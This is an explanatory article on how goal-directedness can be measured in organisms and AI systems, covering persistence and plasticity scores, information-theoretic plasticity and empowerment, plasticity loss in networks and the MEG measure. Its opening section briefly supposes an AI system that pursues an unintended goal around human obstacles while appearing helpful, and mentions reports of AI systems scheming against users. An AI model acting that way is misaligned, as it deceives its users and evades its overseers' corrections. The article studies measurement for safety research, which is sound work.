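# Testing AI systems for goal-directedness: can flexible response to new conditions be measured?

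## What does it mean for a system to be directed at a goal?

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or maintain some outcome and to compensate for disturbances. Systems can have this tendency to different degrees. The outcome can be a place to reach, such as a food source, or a condition to maintain, such as a body temperature of 37°C. Philosophers and biologists have argued about goal-directedness since the 1940s, mainly using animals and self-steering machines as examples. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now try to measure it in trained neural networks and in programs that use language models to help them act.

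*Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, by the biologists Lee and McShea (2020), opens with three cases. A homing torpedo steers by sound towards a ship. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship when they have gone, and it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or the west. A bacterium in a petri dish swims towards a piece of sugar at the centre. Small currents keep knocking it aside, but it still reaches the sugar, whether it starts at the edge of the dish or nearer the middle. A student walking to a lecture stops to greet a friend and then continues to the lecture hall. She would head there whether she started from the dining hall or her dormitory.

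Persistence is the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after being pushed off it. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes. The everyday word "flexibility" covers both. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a system's surroundings, position or actions, made to see how the system responds. For example, a tester could lower a loudspeaker into the water near the torpedo.

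AI safety researchers want to measure goal-directedness because many of their arguments assume that AI systems have it. A common worry is that training will give an AI system a goal its developers did not intend, and that a capable system will pursue this goal coherently, across many situations and around the obstacles that people put in its way. A system that merely strung together learned reactions could also do damage, but the argument would not apply to it in the same way. Good performance on assigned tasks does not show which kind of system one has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that a system with the wrong objective may still look helpful, because helpful behaviour can serve that objective too, so success becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems grow more capable. The paper also warns against inferring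 bad aims too readily, because reports of AI systems scheming against their users are hard to interpret without clear hypotheses, controls or some knowledge of the mechanism.

### Behaviour, mechanism and mind

Saying that a system has a goal can be a claim about its behaviour, its mechanism or its mind. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The behaviour claim, the most modest, is that what the system does fits the goal over a range of conditions. It is true of the torpedo, the bacterium and the student, and an observer can establish this without examining their internal workings.

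The mechanism claim is that a system contains a representation of its goal and uses it to choose its actions. The torpedo is already a contested case. When the target ship moves, the angle of the sound field changes, and several parts of the torpedo respond together to turn the rudder. Some internal state clearly shapes what the torpedo does, but that does not show that the state represents the ship. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks the general question of what makes a state that shapes a system's activity a representation. The question also arises in neuroscience and psychology, where researchers regularly ascribe content to motor commands and error signals.

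The mental-state claim goes further and attributes beliefs and desires, which are about something and help to explain action. The student has them. Salmon illustrates this kind of explanation in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* with his trip to the Groceria Italiana to get fresh pasta. The trip was caused by his earlier desire for pasta and his belief that the shop was a good place to find it, not by the pasta he would later get. The explanation would be just as correct if the shop had sold out. The torpedo's turn doesn't need this kind of explanation, however well it fits the goal.

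Part of the confusion is over terminology. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that "goal-directed behaviour" has meant different things in different fields. Mid-twentieth-century biologists applied it to a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched and even, in a broad sense, to an embryo's development. In the study of animal minds, it means behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. Calling salmon goal-directed is therefore close to a truism in the first sense and a substantial hypothesis about the fish in the second.

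Recent work on AI also merges these claims. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, describes a protocol in which Chiappetta and Mahari score the "intentionality" of AI systems, which they define as a profile of behaviour. Under "purpose", they assess whether a system's goal stays stable when the situation is ambiguous, when an adversary tries to redirect the system, and from one turn of a conversation to the next. These are all matters of behaviour, but the lowest level of the scale is described as "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive", and "no goal representation" is a claim about mechanism. A tester who has watched only the system's behaviour has not observed that a representation is absent.

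### Where the flexibility criterion comes from

The modern discussion began with a wartime engineering problem. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback, in which a system measures the gap between where it is and where it should be and acts to shrink it.

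In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by looking only at an object's outputs and the outside events that modify the object, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if the object supplies the energy for it and it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock doesn't meet this definition because, although somebody designed it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way, its movement doesn't tend towards a final condition. A gun doesn't either, since one can fire it at random, but a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does. Among purposeful systems, they singled out those that receive signals from the goal while they act. Within this group, they distinguished an amoeba, which follows a source wherever it happens to be, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be.

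Some of their examples show why persistence and plasticity need separate names. A snake strikes too quickly for new information about its prey to change the movement. The snake can presumably strike at a frog from many positions, and to that extent its behaviour is plastic, but it can't correct its aim if the frog jumps once the strike is under way. Feedback can also make a machine miss its target. If the machine overshoots and then corrects too strongly, it will swing more and more widely, much as the hand of a patient with damage to the cerebellum does when bringing a glass of water to the mouth.

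Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". A generous interpreter can see almost anything as heading for a goal. Later writers required the system to show its goal by what it does when circumstances change. In 1950, Sommerhoff required flexible adjustment. On Lee and McShea's summary, a goal-directed system modifies its pattern of behaviour with respect to its target so as to attain it. Sommerhoff wanted an account that would hold for people, organisms without intentions and inanimate devices.

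In 1953, the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite distinguished two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and variancy. As Salmon reports them, plasticity is the availability of more than one means to the goal. For example, a rat that finds its usual path through a maze blocked will try another. Variancy is the attainment of the goal under a wide variety of initial and background conditions, as when a torpedo reaches a ship despite evasive manoeuvres and rough water. Later authors have mostly dropped the distinction. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, for example, counts a system as plastic if it achieves an outcome either from different starting positions or along alternative causal paths.

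The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence and tied both to how a system's parts affect one another. In the regulation of water in human blood, for example, a change in one part of the system causes changes in others that keep the water content near 90 per cent. Here, integration means this mutual adjustment of parts towards one outcome. Nagel used it to rule out a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, because the ball always rolls back to the bottom but has no parts that respond to each other. Whether the criterion, in any of these forms, admits too much or too little has been disputed ever since.

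On Nagel's approach, a system's goal depends on how the system is organised now, not on what its maker intended. Tugby notes that a system that came about by accident could still be goal-directed, and recalls Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. For AI, this means that developers' statements about what they trained a network to do are a reason to propose a certain goal, but tests still have to support it.

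Nagel also sorted the rival theories into groups that correspond roughly to the three claims about behaviour, mechanism and mind. He rejected the "intentional view", which models all goal pursuit on conscious human purposes. He argued that it cannot account for a tadpole's development into a frog, because nothing in the tadpole's genetic material much resembles a desire. He also rejected the "program view" of the biologist Ernst Mayr, which holds that a process is goal-directed if an evolved internal program guides it. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed, yet hardly anyone would say that it pursues a goal. His main complaint was that observers cannot see the program, so their confident judgements about goals must rest on behaviour instead. *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* endorses this point.

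Okasha finds this last argument unconvincing, and he seems right. Nagel confused the question of what makes a process goal-directed with the question of how anyone can tell that it is. Behaviour might be the best evidence available even if goal-directedness consisted in something internal, just as a fever is good evidence of an infection without being one. A tester can therefore use flexible behaviour as evidence without first settling the definition, provided that the conclusions don't go beyond what the evidence supports.

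### From a criterion to a test

To operationalise a concept is to replace it, in a study, with a procedure that different people can carry out and whose results they can compare. For goal-directedness, the tester usually names a supposed goal, places the system in various conditions or disturbs it on its way, records what it does, and compares the record with a baseline. The baseline is needed because something that moves at random will also move towards the goal some of the time. Lee and McShea therefore subtract what chance alone would produce before they speak of persistence. They also insist on many trials, because a single path may be entirely due to luck.

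Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. They might be keeping the light around them constant, or they might be following something that usually varies with light, such as the oxygen supply. Because the two vary together in a lake, observation alone can't show which one the plankton follow. Artificial lamps can change the light separately, and Wright took the plankton to be following light. Okasha thinks evolution probably selected the behaviour because it helped them avoid predators. This kind of experiment therefore identifies the outcome that the behaviour tracks under the conditions of the experiment, but not why the organism came to track it.

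Any such procedure yields a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. A good proxy should identify systems that have goals, even when they fail to reach them. A test that counted only captures would give a score of zero to a cat that crouches all afternoon at a mousehole from which nothing emerges, though the cat is surely after something. A good proxy should also exclude systems without goals, such as the clock and (if Nagel is right) the ball in the bowl. These two requirements conflict, because a test lenient enough to attribute a goal to the motionless cat may also attribute one to a doorstop.

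A proxy should also measure more than ability. Suppose two students are equally determined to reach a lecture, but one has a broken ankle. She will arrive later and cope worse with a closed staircase, so a score based on arrival times would wrongly rate her as less goal-directed. The capability confound is this problem that a failure may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. It is especially troublesome with AI systems because their abilities are uneven and often unknown to the tester. Success can also mislead, since a very able system may reach an easy goal with little of the tendency to compensate that the test was supposed to detect.

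Lee and McShea designed their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they decline to name a score above which a system would qualify. That is reasonable for comparing one species of bacterium with another. They also mention AI-driven robots as a possible application, but with AI the open question is often whether the system pursues any goal at all. A measure of degree needs support from some other source to answer that question.

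### Terms for AI systems

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The rule may involve chance, as when a system turns left in seven cases out of ten. An engineer could write down a simple torpedo's policy in a line or two ("turn towards the louder side"). A trained network's policy is implicit in a very large number of numerical settings that training adjusted and no person chose individually, so testers often have to study it through the network's behaviour.

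A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, which testers use to state a supposed goal exactly. For the student, it might assign 1 to reaching the hall before the lecture begins, 0.5 to arriving late and 0 to not arriving. Testers can write down such a function without implying that the student, or a network, contains one. A function that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour, even a stone's, so finding a fit is informative only when there are limits on which goals may be proposed.

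Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it is tested or used. For example, one network might learn which turns to take in each of a thousand mazes, while another learns to look for the exit. The two may behave identically in those mazes but differently when a wall is moved, so most tests in this field involve some change of conditions.

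A language model is a network trained to produce text. It becomes a language-model agent when software lets it act. The model receives a description of the situation and writes a command, the software executes the command and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, its memory and this action loop. A test of flexibility may therefore measure the harness as well as the model. If the harness automatically retries every failed command, the agent will recover from a broken connection without the model doing anything. The same model might stop in a harness without that feature. A tester has to say whether the system under test is the model alone or the model together with its harness.

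## How are persistence and plasticity measured?

The most direct measures need only a record of where a system went and where its goal was. Lee and McShea propose one number for persistence and another for plasticity, both calculated from the paths of moving things. They assume that the goal is outside the system, is stationary and attracts the system, so their method doesn't apply to a rabbit running from a fox. The same arithmetic also works for changes other than movement through space, such as a series of readings of a house's temperature as it approaches the thermostat's setting.

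### Persistence

The persistence score compares the share of moves that go towards the goal with the share that chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the total number of moves, and G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal. R is the probability that something moving at random in the same places would make such a move. The top of the fraction is how much the system beats chance by, and the bottom is the most it could beat chance by. A system that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Scores can fall below 0, but Lee and McShea treat them as chance results when the goal is something that attracts.

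Suppose a robot on a floor divided into squares makes 100 moves, and 80 of them bring it closer to its charging point. In the open, half of all random moves would bring it closer, so R is 0.5 and P is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Beside a wall, the robot may have three possible moves, only one of which brings it closer. R is then 1/3, and P rises to 0.7 because chance would have produced fewer of the 80 good moves.

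Walls can also make the score undefined. In some corners every available move leads closer to the goal, so R is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. R also depends on which moves are allowed. If the robot can't move diagonally and is directly in line with the charging point, only one of its four moves brings it closer, so R is 0.25 even with no wall nearby.

R also has to account for anything else that moves the system. If a magnetic field acts on a bacterium that is looking for food, the tester has to work out how often the field alone would carry the bacterium towards the food. Where conditions vary from place to place, the tester calculates a separate P for each region. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person searching a field for a pizza that he can't smell from more than ten metres away. His persistence is zero beyond that distance and may be high within it, so a single average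 would not describe his persistence in either region.

Persistence means returning to a course after a disturbance, but testers can calculate it without disturbing the system. Lee and McShea reason that how the system reached its current position doesn't matter, so persistence amounts to a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. Testers can therefore use existing recordings, but a system that has never had to correct its course can score as well as one that corrects it constantly.

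The formula also penalizes sensible detours. A student who leaves the dining hall by the back door because the front door is locked may walk away from the lecture hall for a minute. If the tester measures distance in a straight line, all of those steps count as bad moves. Measuring distance along open routes would solve this, but the tester would need a map of them.

### Plasticity

The plasticity score measures how much further a system travels when it starts further away:

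Q = 1/S

To find S, the tester runs the system many times from different distances to the goal and groups runs that started at about the same distance. The tester then plots each group's median path length against its starting distance and fits a straight line through the origin. S is the slope of that line. Medians are safer than means here because a path can't be shorter than the direct route but has no upper limit, so a few very long paths could distort a mean.

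If the median paths from 10, 20 and 30 metres away are 14, 28 and 42 metres long, each extra metre of distance adds 1.4 metres to the median path, so the slope S is 1.4 and Q is about 0.71. A system that always goes straight to the goal has an S of 1 and a Q of 1.

Nagel and Sommerhoff asked only whether a system could reach its goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea considered this test too easy to pass, because even a random walker on a line or an open plane eventually reaches the goal. For Q, they compare the system with a perfect traveller rather than a random walker, because a random walker's path lengths vary so much that they show no stable relation to starting distance.

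Q measures only part of plasticity. The tester varies the starting distance but does not block any paths, so Q would not specifically measure the ability to find another route, as Braithwaite's rat does in its maze.

Behavior can score high on persistence and low on plasticity, or the reverse. Lee and McShea describe a person who always has the goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags. Nearly every step brings him slightly closer, so his persistence is high, but his path is very long, so his plasticity is low. A second person mostly makes small, aimless movements and occasionally heads straight for the goal in a long burst, which gives her low persistence and high plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness may be a composite of several abilities, as some psychologists think intelligence is.

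### A bacterium and a person

Lee and McShea first applied the measures to recordings of *Escherichia coli* from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant, which they can't digest, rose steadily towards one end. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position along the channel every half second and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. They divided the channel into eleven bands and set R at 0.5 throughout.

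Persistence was very low. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a P of 0.045. The bias was consistent across the nine inner bands, which all scored between 0.029 and 0.052. The two end bands scored −0.008 and 0.157, probably because filtering the recordings removed some kinds of path more often than others there.

The low score makes sense given how the bacterium swims. It alternates between straight runs and tumbles that point it in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that, without an attractant, runs last about one second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. The bacterium makes progress because its runs last longer when the concentration is rising, not because it turns towards the attractant, so a healthy bacterium still spends almost half its time going the wrong way. *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis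 assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms* reports an average drift of 2.7 micrometres per second up a gradient of the same chemical, whereas *E. coli* swims at 20 to 60 micrometres per second.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and looked at bacteria that started within a certain distance of it and reached it. For one line, the slope was 1.401, which gives a Q of 0.714. For a second line, nearer the high end of the gradient, the slope was 1.994 and Q was 0.502.

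In the second demonstration, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 units, each about 2.5 centimetres wide. The person started at the centre, touched the plate with one finger and moved along the grid lines until he found the source. The experimenters then moved the source, let the plate cool and warm up again, and repeated the search, for 40 runs in total. They calculated R from the grid and its edges. The table gives some of the results.

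| Distance from the source (units) | Moves towards it | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89 of 136 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3–4 | 85 of 120 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 5–6 | 72 of 132 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 8–9 | 19 of 38 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 13–14 | 4 of 10 | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| 16–17 | 2 of 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At distances of up to 12 units, P was between 0.08 and 0.48. The extreme values at greater distances are each based on a few moves, and the perfect score in the last row is based on two.

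On average, the person began to feel the heat at a distance of 3.9 units. His persistence was significantly higher within that range but still above chance outside it, where he had no heat to follow. Lee and McShea attribute this largely to his search strategy. He could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back towards unexplored ground before reaching them. Their R accounts for edges that physically block a move, but not for a searcher who avoids them. Some of his measured persistence therefore reflects a sensible search strategy rather than a response to the hidden object.

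His paths were long. The slope was 5.673, which gives a Q of 0.176.

### Why the scores do not rank the two

The bacterium scores much higher than the person on plasticity but lower on persistence. Neither result shows which is more goal-directed, because the two tests differed in ways that affect the scores.

The gradient ran the whole length of the bacterium's channel, but the person could feel the heat only from about ten centimetres away. He had to search blindly until he got that close, so his low Q largely reflects how little information he had. This is the capability confound again, since a thermal camera would have improved his score without making him any keener to find the source.

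The geometry also favoured the bacterium. Its path length included only movement along the channel, so swimming sideways did not add to it. The person had to follow the grid lines, but the experimenters measured his starting distance in a straight line. A source three units across and four units up is five units away but takes at least seven steps to reach, so even someone who knew exactly where it was would score only about 0.71 on a set of runs like that.

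Finally, the person's 40 runs all ended at the source, but the bacterial sample left out every path that didn't reach the goal line while the camera was following the bacterium. Lee and McShea acknowledge that this favours short paths but see no reason why it should bias the slope. It probably does, because a bacterium that starts far away gets into the sample only if it swims fairly directly, which makes the slope shallower and raises Q.

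Lee and McShea attach little importance to the difference between the two. They note that a person immersed in the bacterium's solution would be worried about drowning rather than food. They compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on both the organism and its environment, so a comparison means little when both change at once. The measures are better suited to cases where only one changes, such as the same bacteria in two different gradients or successive models of a floor-sweeping robot in the same room.

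This dependence on the test is also a good reason not to set a threshold. The choice of time interval alone can greatly change P. Suppose a bacterium drifts up the gradient at 2.7 micrometres per second while also swimming randomly, with the diffusion constant that *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* gives for unstimulated cells, roughly 500 square micrometres per second. Over 100 seconds it would advance by 270 micrometres on average, give or take about 320. Around 80 per cent of these longer moves would end closer to the goal, so P would be about 0.6. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different experiments, but it shows that a bacterium with a P of 0.04 on half-second moves could score many times higher on longer ones. With a threshold of 0.3, whether it counted as goal-directed would then depend on how often the tester recorded its position. Lee and McShea don't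 rule out that someone will eventually find a meaningful threshold, or a critical combination of the two scores.

### A perfect score without a goal

A hypothetical robot has no sensors and always moves north. If a tester names a charging point due north of it as the goal, every move brings the robot closer, so G/N is 1 and P is 1 for any R below 1. Its path is exactly as long as its starting distance, however far away it begins, so Q is also 1. The robot outscores both the bacterium and the person, although the charging point has no effect on what it does.

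Moving the charging point to the east would expose the fixed routine, because every step north would then take the robot further away. But neither formula requires the tester to move the goal. In the heat experiment, the source moved between runs, so a person who always took the same route would usually have failed. In the channel, the attractant was always at the same end, so a weak current towards that end, or a tendency to swim that way regardless of the chemical, would also have produced slightly more than half good moves. The scores alone can't rule out these explanations, but biologists have plenty of independent evidence that *E. coli* responds to attractants, so the interpretation is safe in this case.

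Lee and McShea could fairly reply that they didn't design the measures for systems like this robot, but a newly trained network may be such a system. High scores show that such a system moved efficiently towards the place the tester named, possibly for reasons unrelated to that place.

### Measuring influence instead of progress

A different approach is to test whether a system's observations affect its actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use information theory to define a quantity that they also call plasticity. Their definition comes from a different tradition than Lee and McShea's and does not involve a goal.

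The basic ingredient is mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. At each step, the measure takes the information that the system's observations so far provide about its next action, beyond what its earlier actions already reveal. It then adds up these amounts. If O stands for observations, A for actions and I for mutual information, and each observation comes just before the corresponding action, the total is:

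I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

This total is called directed information because it counts influence in only one direction. Abel and colleagues extend it to cover any two stretches of time and define a system's plasticity as the highest value this measure reaches across a chosen set of environments.

For example, a robot might face a lamp that turns red or green at random, with equal probability at each step. If the robot always turns left at red and right at green, each observation fully determines its next action, and its plasticity is one bit per step. If it follows this rule nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, its plasticity is about 0.53 bits per step. If it ignores the lamp, its plasticity is zero.

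The always-north robot also scores zero. Abel and colleagues prove that this holds for any system whose actions don't depend on its observations, including one that follows a fixed sequence of moves. The measure avoids the weakness of P and Q, but it has the opposite weakness, because the robot that obeys the lamp gets its full bit per step whether or not turning left or right achieves anything.

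A system can also pursue a goal and score zero for plasticity. Abel and colleagues show that every system scores zero in a fully deterministic environment, where the system's own actions fix everything it will observe. They explain that such an environment could not have unfolded any other way, so the system has no differences to respond to. A torpedo homing in on a stationary ship in perfectly predictable water would score zero even though it steers by sound. A tester has to build some unpredictability into the test to get an informative score.

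The counterpart of plasticity in this framework is empowerment, the greatest influence that a system's actions could have on its later observations. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2005. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because its driver can bring about more outcomes. Empowerment doesn't depend on a goal either. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the formula contains no goal variable, and that the behaviour that maximises empowerment is used to score a situation, not to predict what a person will do.

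Abel and colleagues prove that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence over him and his responsiveness to her are the same quantity. They also prove that a system can't maximise both its plasticity and its empowerment over the same period, because their sum has an upper limit. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever has no effect and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to respond to. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light.

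They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. This condition is so weak that even an ordinary thermostat in a draughty house would meet it, since its readings and the heating affect each other. The proposal may help distinguish agents from clocks, but it doesn't identify goal pursuit.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out which behaviour would maximise a step-by-step version of this plasticity in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy reached about 0.92 bits per step, out of a maximum of one, and had zero empowerment. Another world contained a room that the system could navigate freely and a room in which every action moved it to a random square. The system headed for the random room, where it constantly had surprises to react to but could not control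 where it went next. Almost any goal that depended on reaching a particular square would have been easier to achieve in the other room.

The measure is also hard to apply to real systems. Abel and colleagues do not offer an efficient way to estimate it from data and leave that to future work, whereas calculating P and Q requires only a map and a list of positions.

### Plasticity as the ability to go on learning

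Machine-learning researchers usually use "plasticity" to mean a network's ability to keep learning from new data. Neuroscientists use the word in a related way, for the capacity of experience to change the connections between nerve cells. Both senses concern changes inside the system, while P, Q and directed information between observations and actions concern its behaviour.

The information measure can't distinguish learning from simple reaction. The robot that obeys the lamp scores one bit per step indefinitely without learning anything. Csaky (2026) therefore suggests in *Artificial Agency Program* that a second measure be reported alongside the information measure, such as how much the system's internal settings changed.

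*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) found that a network continually trained with standard methods on a changing series of tasks gradually loses its ability to learn, until it does no better than a much simpler network. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested small language models for plasticity loss. They trained each model on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how quickly its errors fell. The two smallest models began to learn more slowly after the first cycle. A model with 83 million adjustable settings, not counting its vocabulary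 table, slowed only after the seventh, and even the largest, with 314 million, eventually slowed too. Abrupt changes of task seem to make the problem worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks keep their ability to learn for much longer when the tasks change gradually.

None of this directly shows whether a network pursues a goal. Developers often fix a network's settings after training, so it can no longer learn in this sense. It may still steer to the same target from many starting points and so have a high Q. A network that has just begun training may learn readily without having any goal.

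"Persistence" has a second technical meaning. In the study of random walks, it is the tendency to keep moving in the same direction. As Lee and McShea note, a bacterium swimming in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent by this definition, and the always-north robot is maximally persistent wherever its charging point is.

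## How well does a supposed goal predict what a system does?

Measuring progress towards a goal can mislead, because a robot that always moves north can make perfect progress towards a charging point that has no influence on it. Another way to measure goal-directedness is to check how well a supposed goal predicts the system's choices. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

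Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a game-playing computer, the intentional stance is much easier. The central network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win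 at Go" is a much shorter description of this network than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The overview also calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure. Testers can measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior, even though philosophers dispute whether having a goal involves anything more than that.

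Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour isn't enough, because some goal always fits. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) pair a system with an imagined environment, which represents what the system supposedly believes, and a signal that marks success. They call this goal-based description permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible description, though it may be trivial, as when the system succeeds whatever it does. Systems usually have many permissible descriptions.

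A tester therefore needs a stricter requirement. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as an agent's beliefs should, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This check requires a model of the system's inner workings. A tester who can observe only the system's behaviour can instead check whether the goal predicts that behaviour better than some alternative does.

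### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), that measures how much better than chance a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, moves left or right, and gets the cheese if it moves towards it. Suppose it does so 80 per cent of the time.

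The tester begins by writing the supposed goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. MacDermott and colleagues build a model for every possible level of success, because assuming that the mouse always succeeds would rule out clumsy mice. At each level, they choose the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) Such a model assumes only how often the mouse gets the cheese, and doesn't add other tendencies, such as a preference for the left. Here, each model describes a mouse that approaches the cheese with some fixed probability, whichever side the cheese is on.

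The tester then finds the model that best predicts the real mouse. The measure of accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the mouse actually did. Perfect prediction gives 0, and worse predictions give more negative numbers. The best model here approaches the cheese with probability 0.8, and its accuracy is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Finally, the tester subtracts the accuracy of chance. A coin toss gives each move a probability of one half, so its accuracy is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69), or 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts its moves perfectly, so the mouse's MEG is 0 − (−0.69), or 0.69.

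The general formula is:

MEG(π) = maxₘ E[ Σ ( ln m(a | o) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, and m is any of the models from the second step. The system observes o and takes action a from n available actions. Σ sums over the decisions in a run, and E averages over the runs that π produces.

When a system makes many decisions in a row, each model chooses actions with higher expected utility more often, and a single number, β, sets how strong this tendency is. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows its behaviour approaches the best possible policy. An algorithm raises β while the real system achieves more utility than the model and lowers it while the system achieves less, until their utilities match.

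MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how strongly the evidence favours the goal-directed model over a random one. Ten moves by the mouse that never misses are 1,024 times as probable under the goal-directed model as under a coin toss. Ten typical moves by the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time are only about seven times as probable.

### Three properties and a mouse that hates cheese

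MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score. Utilities of +2 and −2 express the same preference for cheese as +1 and −1, but a simpler method that fixed β at 1 would treat them differently. The accuracy for the mouse that never misses would be −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, even though its behavior is the same. MEG avoids this because both utility functions lead to the same set of models.

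They also prove that the score ranges from zero, for a system that acts at random, to a maximum for one that always takes the uniquely best action. The maximum is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. It is 0.69 for a single two-way choice and 6.9 for ten, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

The third property is that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. A mouse has no influence on tomorrow's weather, so all its policies do equally well at producing sunshine. The only model available is the most random of these policies, the coin toss, which is also the baseline, so the model can't predict the mouse's behavior any better than the baseline does.

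A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. This follows from the first property, because the rescaling can use any number except zero, and multiplying by −1 turns a goal of reaching the cheese into a goal of avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are accidental, which applies equally to consistent avoidance. They add that a tester could give a negative sign to systems that do worse than chance. The sign would matter a great deal in a safety test, because without it an AI system that reliably deletes a file would get the same score as one that reliably protects it.

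MEG handles fixed routines better than the progress scores do, but only if the test conditions vary. When the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a mouse that always moves left gets it half the time and scores zero. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69.

### Which goals may the tester propose?

A tester may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. The tester can choose the variables of interest, such as those preferences, and have an algorithm search for the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behaviour. In the mouse and cheese example, there are effectively three candidates, which assign more utility to getting the cheese, more to missing it, or the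 same to both.

The choice of variables matters because it can exclude utility functions made to fit whatever the system did. If the tester includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But a tester who leaves out the variable the system is pursuing may get a misleadingly low score.

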